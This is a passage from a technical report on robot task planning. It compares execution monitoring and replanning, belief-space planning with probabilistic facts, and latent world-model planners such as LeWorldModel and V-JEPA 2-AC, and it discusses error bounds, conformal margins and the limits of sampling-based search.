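After the first stage, about one trial in five still had a plan for the wrong task. PDDL written from text alone can also be solvable without being faithful to the task. Carrying out the plan and comparing it with the demonstration corrected most of these errors. The method assumes that the robot can observe everything and that the outcome of each action is certain. The resulting domain file covers only the demonstrated task, and the model's misjudgements can introduce errors into correct files.

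### Checking each step and planning again

Execution monitoring means comparing the world with the plan while the robot works. In Guo and colleagues' system, a vision-language model checks an action's preconditions before the robot acts and its effects afterwards. If an effect is missing, the robot tries the action again. If a precondition fails, the model writes a new problem file from the current image, and Fast Downward uses it to make a new plan.

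In one test, a robot had to put three fruits in a bowl while a person took the second fruit out of its gripper and returned it to the table. A robot following a PDDL plan without checks carried on as if it still held the fruit, and so did one following a plan written directly by the vision-language model. With checks, the robot detected the loss, missed the fruit on its first new attempt, detected that too, and finished the task. The PDDL helped only because the robot compared the effects stated in it with the scene. In a stacking task where someone moved a block during the first grasp, the system never succeeded without checks, because one wrong block spoils everything above it.

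Some systems build reactions into the plan. According to the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), one of them turns PDDL plans into behaviour trees, which specify what the robot should do when a condition fails. *ProAct-VLM* (2026) monitors the whole scene during execution, so it can replan as soon as something changes.

Replanning restores the model-relative guarantee from the current state onward if the new reading of the state is correct. It can also make up for unreliable skills. Suppose the gripper drops the box on one attempt in ten, and the box always lands where the robot can pick it up again. With up to three attempts and a perfect monitor, the robot fails one time in a thousand. If the monitor misses one drop in ten, the failure rate rises to about 1.2%, nearly all of it from missed drops. Replanning can't undo a broken glass, correct a wrong goal or reveal a lock that has no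 predicate.

### Planning with facts that remain uncertain

Replanning also fails when the robot keeps making the same wrong assumption. If a bowl is inside a closed cabinet, a robot that treats it as reachable will plan to fetch it, fail, and produce the same plan again. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) uses the vision-language model's probability for each fact instead of a yes or no. If the model's most likely answer is that it can't tell, the fact gets a probability of 50%. The method updates these probabilities as new images come in, so three readings that each give 70% for the same answer combine to about 93%.

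The system then collects the most likely states until their total probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%, and looks for one plan that works from all of them. For the bowl, that plan starts with opening the cabinet. The robot replans if the plan has become too improbable, if the next action might be unsafe, or if the plan ends without reaching the goal.

Azran and colleagues prove that the true state is in the collection if the sum of the errors in the probabilities, taken over all facts, is less than the threshold. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 98% to the correct value of each of nine facts, but only 30% to the correct value of a tenth. A yes-or-no reading would get the tenth wrong. The errors total 9 × 0.02 + 0.7 = 0.88, which is below the threshold of 0.9, so the true state is in the collection and the plan still has to work from it.

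The test used GPT-4.1 on a harder version of the household benchmark, in which the simulator no longer gave the robot information about hidden objects.

| Tasks | Model plans directly | Planner with yes-or-no facts | Planner with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20.0% | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| Medium | 7.1% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| Hard | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% |

On the hard tasks, it called the planner about twice per task, compared with ten times for the planner with yes-or-no facts.

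Sometimes no single plan works from every likely state, as in the two-room task when the robot doesn't know whether the door is open. The user can then lower the threshold until only the likelier case remains, but the plan may fail if the other case is true. Azran and colleagues also prove that repeated looks at an unchanging scene eventually yield a plan that works from the true state, but only if the model rates the right answer as more likely whenever a fact is visible. If it misreads the same door in the same way in every image, each new look raises the estimated probability of the wrong answer.

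## How does planning with a learned latent world model work?

The robots in the previous section turned camera images into named facts before planning. A latent planner uses latent states instead of named facts. One neural network, the encoder, produces these states from images, and another, the predictor, estimates how actions change them. A search program then looks for actions whose predicted result resembles an image of the goal.

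### The encoder, the predictor and the cost

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small model of this kind that trains on one graphics card in a few hours. Its encoder turns an image *o* into a latent state *z*:

*z* = enc(*o*)

The image has 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values, and the latent state has 192 numbers. The predictor takes a latent state and an action *a* and returns an estimate of the next latent state:

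*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ = pred(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

On some tasks it also receives the two previous latent states, which helps because a single image doesn't show how fast things are moving.

Both networks learn from recordings that contain images and the actions taken between them. At each step, training adjusts the networks to reduce the squared distance ‖*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ₊₁‖² between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the image that came next. The recordings need no labels, and the robot in them doesn't have to be doing anything useful.

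To plan, the program encodes the current image and applies the predictor repeatedly, feeding each prediction back in with the next action. After *H* actions it compares the result with the encoding of a goal image, *z*_g = enc(*o*_g):

cost = ‖*ẑ*_H − *z*_g‖²

The predictor takes the place of the transition function *T*, but it doesn't rule out impossible actions. *T* is undefined when an action is impossible, so a classical planner can't include that action in a plan. The predictor returns 192 numbers for any action in any state. If the robot tries to open the door with its gripper full, a good predictor returns a state in which the door is still closed, and the plan scores badly because it makes no progress.

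### Searching for actions by sampling

Robot actions are usually continuous quantities, such as how far to move the gripper, so the planner can't try every possible action. Most latent planners use the *cross-entropy method* (CEM). It samples many action sequences at random, keeps the few with the lowest cost, and samples new ones near those.

One round of CEM is easy to work out by hand if the latent state is a single number. Suppose the robot is at *z* = 0, the goal is at 2, and an action adds to the state, so that pred(*z*, *a*) = *z* + *a*. CEM samples four sequences of two actions.

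| Candidate | Predicted final state | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1 |
| (1.5, 1.0) | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| (1.0, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| (−1.0, 0.5) | −0.5 | 6.25 |

The second and third candidates are the best two. Their mean is (1.25, 0.75), which ends at 2 and has a cost of 0. In the next round, CEM would sample around this mean with a standard deviation of 0.25 for each action, because both sequences differ from the mean by 0.25 in each action.

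The search needed so few rounds here because one candidate happened to overshoot by as much as the other fell short. Real problems take more. LeWorldModel samples 300 sequences per round and keeps the best 30. It runs 30 rounds on its hardest pushing task and 10 on the others. Each sequence has five steps of five small movements each, so a plan covers 25 movements.

Averaging the best sequences can also produce a bad plan. If half of them pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, their mean runs into it. Maes and colleagues note that CEM may not find the lowest-cost sequence when the cost has several low points, and that it struggles as actions get more complicated. Because the networks are differentiable, a planner could instead adjust the actions by gradient descent. On the pushing task, the best gradient method they tried succeeded in 84% of trials with LeWorldModel, compared with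 96% for CEM.

### Carrying out part of the plan and planning again

Small prediction errors add up over a long sequence. Latent planners therefore use *model predictive control* (MPC), in which the robot carries out only the first part of a plan, takes a new image and plans again from there.

Suppose the robot carries out the first action of the plan above, but its wheels slip and it reaches 1 instead of 1.25. If it continues with the old plan, it adds 0.75 and stops at 1.75. If it takes a new image and plans again, the search starts from 1 and chooses actions that add up to 1, so the robot reaches the goal. Replanning corrects the state the search starts from but does not change the predictor.

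Designers choose how much of a plan to carry out before replanning. In LeWorldModel's tests, the agent carried out all 25 planned movements before replanning and was allowed 50 in total, so each attempt used at most two plans. With V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-arm model that Assran and colleagues built on their video encoder, the robot replans after each action.

### Collapse, and how to prevent it

The training objective has a useless solution. If the encoder returns the same latent state for every image, the predictor can achieve zero prediction error by always returning that state too. This failure is called *collapse*. In the one-dimensional example, a collapsed encoder would place both the start and the goal at 0, so every candidate would have a cost of 0 and CEM could not rank them.

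One way to prevent collapse is to freeze the encoder. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trained only a predictor on top of DINOv2, an image encoder already trained on a large image collection. It reached goals given as images in 98% of trials in a maze, 96% in a room divided by a wall, 92% with a two-joint arm and 90% on Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a given position and angle. Success fell to 34% when the block had a shape not in the training recordings.

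The frozen encoder has to keep the right details, because training can't add them later. DINO-WM represents an image with one vector for each patch. When Zhou and colleagues used DINO's single summary vector for the whole image instead, success on Push-T dropped from 90% to 44%.

LeWorldModel trains its encoder from scratch and prevents collapse with a penalty called SIGReg. For each batch of images, SIGReg projects the latent states onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from a standard bell curve. A collapsed encoder produces a single spike in every direction, which gives a large penalty. The full training objective is

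loss = prediction error + 0.1 × SIGReg

A theorem by Cramér and Wold justifies this approach. It implies that if a distribution's projections match those of a Gaussian in every direction, the distribution is that Gaussian. SIGReg checks only a sample of directions, but Maes and colleagues found that the number sampled hardly affected planning. LeWorldModel has one weight that matters, whereas PLDM, an earlier model trained from scratch, needed an objective with seven terms and six weights to tune.

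*Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposed another remedy for collapse. During training, an extra network must predict the robot's actions from the difference between two latent states. If the encoder collapsed, this difference would always be zero and the network could not recover the actions. This training also forces different actions to have different effects in latent space, which a planner needs to compare them.

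### LeWorldModel on four simulated tasks

Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on Push-T and three other tasks. In Reacher, a two-joint arm must reach a given pose. In Cube, a simulated robot arm moves a cube. In Two-Room, a dot must go through a door from one room to another. This is simpler than this report's example of the same name because the dot has nothing to carry. Each goal was an image from the same recording as the start, 25 movements later, so every goal was reachable.

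In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026) listed the published results and repeated the tests with 500 attempts per task. They used the released LeWorldModel, trained DINO-WM and Delta-JEPA themselves, and measured how often random actions succeed. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Task | Random actions | LeWorldModel, published | DINO-WM, published | LeWorldModel, repeated | DINO-WM, repeated | Delta-JEPA, repeated |
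|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 25 | 87 | 100 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| Reacher | 11 | 86 | 79 | 82 | 77 | 86 |
| Push-T | 2 | 96 | 74 | 86 | 76 | 94 |
| Cube | 46 | 74 | 86 | 70 | 79 | 80 |

LeWorldModel beat DINO-WM on Reacher and Push-T and lost on Two-Room and Cube. Its lead on Push-T is uncertain. Much the same group reran the comparison in *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), and LeWorldModel scored 94% to DINO-WM's 92%. The gap probably depends on whether DINO-WM also receives the robot's position as an input, which the published comparison left out. The Cube results are less impressive because random actions succeeded almost half the time. This is probably because the cube often has little distance to cover in 25 movements.

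The loss on Two-Room is odd because Two-Room is the easiest task. Maes and colleagues suggest that the SIGReg penalty caused the loss by pushing the encoder to spread the dot's position, which is only two numbers, over 192 dimensions. A *probe*, a small model trained to read one quantity from the latent state, recovered the position almost perfectly, and a simple linear probe did better on LeWorldModel's states than on DINO-WM's. So the encoder kept the position, but distance in latent space was apparently a poor guide to the goal. Delta-JEPA uses the same kind of encoder and predictor without SIGReg and solved all or nearly all Two-Room tasks, which fits this explanation.

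*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) also suggests that the cost function used to score plans can cause failures. With the usual latent distance as the cost, LeWorldModel reached 84% of Two-Room goals 25 steps away and 13.3% of goals 100 steps away. Replacing the distance with a learned estimate of each state's value raised the same model's success rates to 100% and 73%.

On Cube, the probes found that some information was missing. They could barely recover the gripper's angle from LeWorldModel's latent states (a correlation of 0.21 with the true angle, against 0.92 for DINO-WM), and they recovered the cube's rotation poorly from every model. Probes partly make up for the lack of named facts, since an engineer can check whether the encoding kept a particular quantity, but the engineer has to think of that quantity first.

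### Robot arms

V-JEPA 2-AC has a frozen encoder with about a billion parameters and a predictor with 300 million. An action is seven numbers that give the changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The cost adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. Assran and colleagues compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robots and outputs actions without planning. They had adapted Octo to recordings from the same collection. Each figure in the table covers 20 trials, ten in each of the two laboratories.

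| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

To pick up and place an object, the planner received three images in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. Whoever supplied the images had already worked out the order of the steps. In the comparison for which Assran and colleagues give the planner's settings, it looked only one action ahead.

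They also mapped the cost for one reaching movement. The correct action moved the gripper by 0.1 along one axis, but the cost was lowest at about 0.05. A robot that planned only once with this cost would stop about halfway, but with MPC it replans after each move and covers more of the distance each time. Camera placement was a weakness because the model has to infer from the image which direction is "left" or "forward". The team tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

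In October 2026, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, tested how much a larger predictor helps. They kept a newer version of the same encoder frozen and trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot, about a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had. The prediction error *L* followed a regular curve in the training compute *C*, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

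*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* · *C*^(*α* − *γ* ln *C*)

*E* is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which were around 0.2, to within about 0.001. Most of the remaining error was already *E*, so Zholus and colleagues expect further progress to need more varied recordings as well as larger models. But *E* also fell when they trained the predictor to look ten steps ahead instead of two.

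Planning ability in a simulated kitchen appeared in stages as training compute increased. Models could move the gripper to a given pose after about 10²⁰ training operations, and could do so while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰. Getting around an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²² operations. No model could push an object towards a target until about 10²², even though any movement in the right direction counted as success.

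On a real robot arm, the planner received a single image of the finished task. The table compares the two largest predictors with π₀-FAST and π₀.₅, which turn text instructions directly into actions.

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick up and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | image | 60% | 30% | 21% |
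| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | image | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Zholus and colleagues treat the text-driven models as a rough reference because the goals and training differ. They suspect that those models did badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in their training data. The newer model is much larger than V-JEPA 2-AC, but its 27% for picking up and placing is far below V-JEPA 2-AC's 65% to 80%. The experimental setups differed, but the missing intermediate images are a likely reason for the gap.

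### Planners that learn from rewards

PlaNet, an older latent planner introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), also learned a transition model in latent space and searched it with CEM. But it learned to predict reward, a number the environment gives for doing well at a task, and chose the actions with the highest predicted reward. Dreamer uses experience simulated by its model to train a policy, which is a network that picks actions directly, so the trained policy can act without planning. MuZero learned to play board games and Atari games from rewards, and it plans with its learned model during play.

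A reward specifies the task, so these systems need no goal image. But their models are tied to the tasks that supplied the rewards, whereas DINO-WM or LeWorldModel can pursue any goal that an image can show. Zhou and colleagues took three systems that normally learn to predict rewards and trained them on their recordings without any rewards. DreamerV3 did as well as DINO-WM on the maze and the wall but reached only 30% on Push-T. IRIS reached 32% on Push-T and 4% on the wall, and TD-MPC2 failed every task scored by success rate. These results don't measure how well the three systems perform with rewards.

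### What this approach needs, and what it can do without

Nobody has to write predicates, preconditions or a description of the task. In the two-room task, recordings of the robot failing to open the door with its gripper full could teach the predictor that the door won't open in that situation. But if a skilled operator made the recordings and always opened the door before picking anything up, the predictor would have no such failures to learn from, much like the optimistic learner in the first section. LeWorldModel's Push-T recordings all came from expert demonstrations.

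The recordings also have to include the actions, which ordinary video lacks, and resemble what the robot will see later. In one Push-T test in *stable-worldmodel*, LeWorldModel succeeded in 50.8% of trials, and changing the background colour reduced this to 6%.

The planner also needs a goal image, so someone has to photograph the box in room B before the robot has put it there. For the real-arm trials, Zholus and colleagues got this picture by running a scripted motion and placing the object by hand. For models that use 3D scans instead of camera images, Oberweger and colleagues trained a small network to turn a target position into a goal latent state. Planning towards that state worked about as well as planning towards a real scan, but the method requires recordings labelled with the positions of the objects.

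A goal image also specifies more than the user may care about. The PDDL goal `(box-at box1 b)` accepts any final state with the box in B. A photograph of the finished task also shows the robot's position, so a plan that leaves the box in B but the robot in the other room gets a higher cost. Oberweger and colleagues saw a related effect on Cube, where the target fixed the cube's position but not the arm's. Their network used the current latent state to fill in the rest of the scene, and success fell by up to 10 points without it.

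## What can be proved about a plan made in latent space?

A latent planner ends with a distance from the goal, so a proof that its plan works has to connect that distance to the world. Suppose the predicted final latent state lies at distance *d* from the encoding of the goal image, the prediction is off by at most *E*, and every state within distance *τ* of that encoding satisfies the goal. The real final state then lies within *d* + *E* of the encoding, so the plan works if

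*d* + *E* ≤ *τ*

The planner calculates *d*, and somebody has to establish *τ*. Most of the theory concerns *E*.

### How prediction errors grow

Let *e* be the largest error the predictor makes in one step from a correctly encoded state. Let *L* be the predictor's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between two latent states under the same action. Two states *δ* apart then lead to predictions at most *L* × *δ* apart.

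The planner starts from the encoding of a real image, so after one step the error is at most *e*. The next prediction starts from a state that is off by up to *e*. The predictor stretches this to at most *Le* and adds a new error of up to *e*. Each further step again multiplies the old error by *L* and adds *e*, so after *H* steps the error is at most

*e* + *Le* + … + *L*^(*H*−1)*e* = *e*(*L*^*H* − 1) / (*L* − 1)

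or simply *He* if *L* = 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proved a bound of this kind for models that predict probabilities. With *e* = 0.01, it gives these values:

| *L* | 5 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 4.7 |

LeWorldModel's training pushes each of the 192 numbers in a latent state towards a standard normal distribution, so two unrelated latent states are about 20 apart. An error of 4.7 is about a quarter of that distance.

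The bound describes the worst case, in which every new error points in the direction that the predictor stretches most. Real errors usually grow more slowly. But designers can't simply train a predictor with a small *L*, because the world also stretches some differences. If the gripper closes a few millimetres too far to one side, it misses the box, so two nearly identical states lead to very different ones. A predictor that gets both outcomes right must have a large *L* there. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *On Training in Imagination* that lowering *L* may raise *e*.

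Replanning limits *H* to the number of steps the robot takes before it looks again. V-JEPA 2-AC replans after every action, so only one step's error builds up between observations. But the bound then covers only that step, and a series of well-predicted steps can still end in the wrong place, as happened in Alrasheed and colleagues' tests with exact predictions.

### Why nobody knows the one-step error

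Engineers can measure the prediction error for each transition in recordings they kept out of training, but *e* has to cover every transition the plan might use, and the planner chooses its own actions. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that the usual latent cost does not keep those actions, or the states they lead to, close to the training data.

For example, if the recordings never show the robot trying the door between the two rooms with a full gripper, the model's prediction for that case could be completely wrong, and testing on similar recordings would not reveal the error.

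A common way to spot unreliable predictions is to train several predictors and distrust a prediction when they disagree, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. This often helps in practice, but it gives no bound on *e*, because predictors trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake.

### From prediction errors to the value of a plan

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning that Kearns and Singh published in 2002, describes how errors in a model affect the estimated value of a fixed way of acting. In its usual form, the lemma assumes that the model's probabilities for the next state are nearly right for every state and action. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the resulting error in value grows with the square of the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter.

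This form doesn't suit a latent predictor that returns a single next state. If the prediction is off by a hair, it gives probability 1 to a state that never occurs, which counts as the largest possible error. Timor and colleagues state the lemma in terms of distances instead. For a fixed sequence of actions, it becomes

|*J* − *Ĵ*| ≤ *e*ᵣ / (1 − *γ*) + *γLᵣe* / ((1 − *γ*)(1 − *γL*))

*J* is the total reward in the world and *Ĵ* is the total reward in the model. The discount *γ*, a number below 1, reduces the weight of each later reward. *Lᵣ* limits how quickly the reward can change with the state, and *e*ᵣ is the largest error in the predicted reward. The second term is the earlier bound on error growth, discounted and summed over all steps.

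The formula holds only if *γL* is less than 1, so with *L* = 1.2, *γ* must be below about 0.83. At *γ* = 0.8, *Lᵣ* = 1 and *e* = 0.01, the second term is 1, which is informative because rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to as much as 5. But at this *γ*, a reward 25 steps away has only 0.4% of the weight of an immediate one. A planner with a distant goal would need a *γ* above 0.83, where the formula gives no bound.

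Timor and colleagues tested the lemma on 525 small problems for which they knew every constant. The bound always held, but it was typically 29 times larger than the actual error in one group of problems and 286 times larger in the other. In a few problems, the actual error came within 0.1% of the bound, so no formula that uses only these constants could be much tighter on every problem.

Training can reduce the effect of a long horizon on error. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) analysed models that predict the outcome of several actions at once instead of feeding each prediction into the next. For 25 steps, this reduces the multiplier on the main error term from 300 to 24, but a smaller term keeps the multiplier of 300.

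A planner also compares many plans, so a single bad prediction can decide which one it chooses. Suppose the predicted cost of every plan it considers is within Δ of the true cost. The chosen plan has the lowest predicted cost, and its true cost is at most Δ above that prediction. The predicted cost of the best plan is at most Δ above its true cost. The chosen plan is therefore at most 2Δ worse than the best one considered. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) builds its theory around the largest gap between predicted and true cost, and argues that the usual training objective, the average prediction error, is the wrong target.

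The largest error can be far bigger than the average error. LeWorldModel's search scores 9,000 action sequences for each plan on its hardest pushing task. If their predicted costs were off by 0.01 on average, one of them could still be off by 90. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) frames the requirement as ranking, because planning needs candidate plans in the right order, while training only optimizes accuracy on recorded futures.

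### A bound that starts from the training loss

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, tried to connect planning directly to how well a JEPA was trained. They consider a finite list of observations and, for each action, a table of how often each observation follows another. They show that their version of JEPA training amounts to approximating rescaled versions of these tables using latent states of *k* numbers. The training risk *R* is the total squared error of the approximation for the action where that error is largest.

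Their main theorem concerns the probability of reaching the goal observation. It compares the best possible plan of *H* steps with the plan that looks best in latent space, and bounds the average difference:

lost probability of reaching the goal ≤ 2*Hc*√*R*

The constant *c* is the square root of the largest ratio between how often some observation follows an action and how often some observation is the starting point. It is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if all observations are equally common. The theorem assumes that:

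- every action has exactly one outcome in each state;
- the search finds the actions that minimise the predicted latent distance exactly;
- averaged over goals, the goal observation is equally common after every action;
- all latent states and predictions have the same length;
- training includes an extra term that spreads the latent states out.

The extra term is the least worrying of these requirements. When Cui and colleagues added it to LeWorldModel, success rates rose slightly on three tasks, for example from 90.7% to 91.3% on Push-T. Exact minimisation is harder to justify, because CEM can miss the best action sequence.

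With *c* = 1 and *R* = 0.0001, the bound is 0.1 for a five-step plan, so the planner would lose at most ten percentage points. For 50 steps the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing, because a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

An *R* as small as 0.0001 is also unattainable for most tasks. Another of the paper's theorems shows that the smallest *R* possible with *k* latent numbers is the sum of the squares of all but the *k* largest singular values of the rescaled table. When every action has one outcome, the table's columns have length 1 and never overlap, so it has one singular value of 1 for each distinct next observation, and *R* is at least the number of these observations minus *k*. If a robot can see 1,000 different images after some action and its latent state has 192 numbers, *R* is at least 808, and the bound for five steps is at least 284. An *R* below 1 would require at least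 as many latent numbers as there are possible next images, which defeats the purpose of compressing them.

The proof for several steps also has a gap. It uses the one-step theorem at every step, but that theorem is about an action chosen to bring the next latent state as close as possible to a target. The planner minimises only the distance at the end of the plan, so its earlier actions may not meet this condition. In the two-room task, for example, opening the door is useful only because of the steps that follow.

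A second version of the bound accounts for training on a limited number of examples. It adds a constant equal to 2 minus an average of ratios of the form

*w*(*x*₀, *x*_g, *a*)² / (*w*(*x*₀) *w*(*x*_g | *a*))

where *w*(*x*₀, *x*_g, *a*) is the probability that *x*₀ comes first and *x*_g follows under action *a*. The probability of both events can't exceed the probability of either, so every ratio is at most 1 and the constant is at least 1. The bound on the lost probability is therefore at least 1 for any model, any plan length and any amount of data, and it carries no information.

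Cui and colleagues also conclude qualitatively that a larger latent state loses less information but needs more data. This is plausible and consistent with their experiments, but it isn't a guarantee about any plan.

*Beyond a single latent space* (2026) summarises a theorem about the encoder that Klindt and colleagues proved in 2026. In a certain class of worlds, a latent state with a bell-curve distribution recovers the true quantities behind the images up to a linear transformation. This gives a reason for penalties like SIGReg. The theorem covers worlds whose statistics don't change over time and whose next state is a function of the current one plus random noise. The two-room task falls outside this class because a door that is either open or closed doesn't have a bell-curve distribution. Even where the theorem applies, a linear transformation can stretch some directions more than others,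 so nearness in latent space may not match nearness in the world.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

*Conformal prediction* does not require knowing *e* for every state. It sets a margin by ranking the prediction errors on recordings kept out of training. Suppose an engineer has 99 such transitions and takes the 90th smallest error as the margin. If a new transition comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of staying within the margin. This works for any predictor, but a bad one gets a wide margin.

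The argument requires the new transition and the old ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change the probability of the sequence.

The margin must hold at every step of a plan, so *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) divides the permitted failure rate among the steps. If a ten-step plan may fail 10% of the time, each step may fail 1% of the time. The method then needs at least 99 transitions to give a finite margin, and with exactly 99 the margin is the largest error among them.

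Their planner surrounds its planned path with a tube, which has a region for each step that allows for errors up to the margin and for the robot's corrections. They prove that the true latent states stay inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is the chosen failure rate. Besides exchangeability, the theorem assumes that the tube's margins cover those along the robot's actual path, and that the controller works for a linear approximation of the predictor. The planner keeps the tube away from latent states that a separate classifier marks as forbidden. This classifier learned from labelled images and has its own error margin.

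In simulation, the robot had to keep its gripper below 9 cm while moving a cube. It did so in 94% of 35 trials when the planner used tubes, in 31% when it used the same constraint without tubes, and in none when it had no constraint. The robot also kept a rope clear of an obstacle in every trial, but reached the goal in 89% of them. The theorem guarantees that the robot stays in the tube, but not that the tube ends at the goal. On unconstrained Push-T, where success often depends on moving around the block first, the planner succeeded in 52% of trials.

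In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) allow a margin for error in the predicted dynamics. Their method, LUCID, uses a world model that predicts a probability distribution over next latent states. It considers every distribution within a set distance of the predicted one, excludes those that often lead to states unlike the training data, and looks for actions that still work under the worst remaining distribution. One test used a simulated car whose steering randomly reversed.

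Transitions within one recording depend on each other, so they aren't exchangeable. Seo and Bajcsy instead rank recordings by the largest error in each. At the 1% failure rate they used for the car, a new recording from the same source stays within the margin at every step with probability at least 99%. They also calibrate the test for unfamiliar states, which guarantees that it accepts most familiar states but not that it rejects unfamiliar ones.

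This doesn't make the robot's actions 99% safe. A neural network searches for the worst case and may miss it. The network may also leave the permitted set, since doing so only incurs a penalty. Another network learns which states are safe, with no guarantee that it is right. Still, on a real robot arm, LUCID's safety monitor reduced failures from 44% to 13%. When the robot chose among several proposed actions, success rose from 35% to 70%.

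All of these margins apply to latent states. If the encoder maps a locked door and an unlocked one to the same latent state, the true latent state can stay inside every margin even when a locked door blocks the robot.

### When the planner changes the data

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail, because a planner doesn't act like the person or program that made the recordings. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured the effect of this difference using a released DINO-WM and 192 one-step transitions from 15 runs of a real robot arm. The model's errors were larger for larger movements, with a correlation of 0.80. Without changing the model, they then set 90% margins on samples that favoured small movements and tested them on samples that favoured large ones.

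| Shift towards large movements | Ordinary 90% margins hold | Reweighted margins hold |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| mild | 81.6% | 90.6% |
| medium | 69.0% | 91.8% |
| strong | 55.0% | 90.9% |

The reweighted margins weight each measured error by how much more often such a transition occurs in the new data than in the old. A simple classifier trained to tell old data from new can estimate these weights before anyone observes the new outcomes. Mittal and Gupta prove that errors in the weights reduce the guaranteed coverage by at most the *total variation* between the real new data and the data that the estimated weights describe. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In their test, total variation stayed below 1%, partly because they had created the shift with a formula that the classifier could fit exactly,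 and a planner's shift would be harder to estimate.

Under the strongest shift, the correction let a few heavily weighted transitions dominate, so the 500 calibration transitions had an effective sample size of only about 73. Capping every weight at five made the sample more balanced, but the margins then held only 83.8% of the time.

Reweighting also can't help with actions that never occur in the recordings: if the robot never tried the door with a full gripper, there is no error to reweight. Mittal and Gupta's guarantee also covers one step at a time, and only on average. If nine movements in ten are through free air and one makes contact with an object, margins that hold 90% of the time could fail at every contact.

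Calibrating on the planner's own runs would reduce the mismatch, but if the planner takes the margins into account, new margins change its actions and therefore its data. Nath and colleagues collected their calibration data from varied random runs and require the tube to stay in a region that contains most of this data, which makes the assumption more plausible but does not prove it. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which studies safe planning in changing environments, leaves shifts caused by the planner's own behaviour to future research.

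### What sampling can't establish

Even with an exact predictor, the search would limit what a latent planner can guarantee. CEM always returns the best sequence it found and cannot report that no plan exists. Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026), in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models*, ran it on the same 50 Push-T problems with different numbers of predictions per plan. It solved none with 750 or 1,500 predictions, 21 with 2,500, 43 with 15,000 and 46 with 45,000. The failures with 1,500 predictions didn't show that the problems were impossible, and neither do the four with 45,000.

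Classical forward search can prove that no plan exists because it eventually runs out of new states. Latent states are continuous, so the search keeps reaching new ones and never finishes. One could instead try every sequence on a fine grid of actions and use *L* to bound the results between grid points. But for a plan of 25 movements with two numbers each, trying ten values per number would give 10⁵⁰ sequences.

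CEM doesn't guarantee an optimal plan either, because it can settle on a local minimum of the cost function that isn't the lowest. Gao and colleagues replaced it with tree searches from robot motion planning, which keep branching into unexplored states. On a real arm, one of these searches solved 29 of 30 pushing problems, compared with 23 for CEM. Under suitable conditions, such searches can have a weaker form of completeness, in which the chance of missing an existing plan falls towards zero as the tree grows. But Gao and colleagues stop the search at a fixed number of states, so a plan may still exist when the search fails to find one.

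Even a complete and optimal search would give guarantees that hold only in the learned model. If the predictor has wrongly learned that the door opens when the gripper is full, the search may return the plan that gets the robot stuck. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method, noting that reaching the goal in the learned model "does not guarantee success".

VAL checks a PDDL plan against rules that a person can read and correct. But running the predictor again on a latent plan only repeats the same predictions, including the wrong ones, so an independent check has to come from a simulator or the robot itself.

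## Why can a latent planner be confident and wrong?

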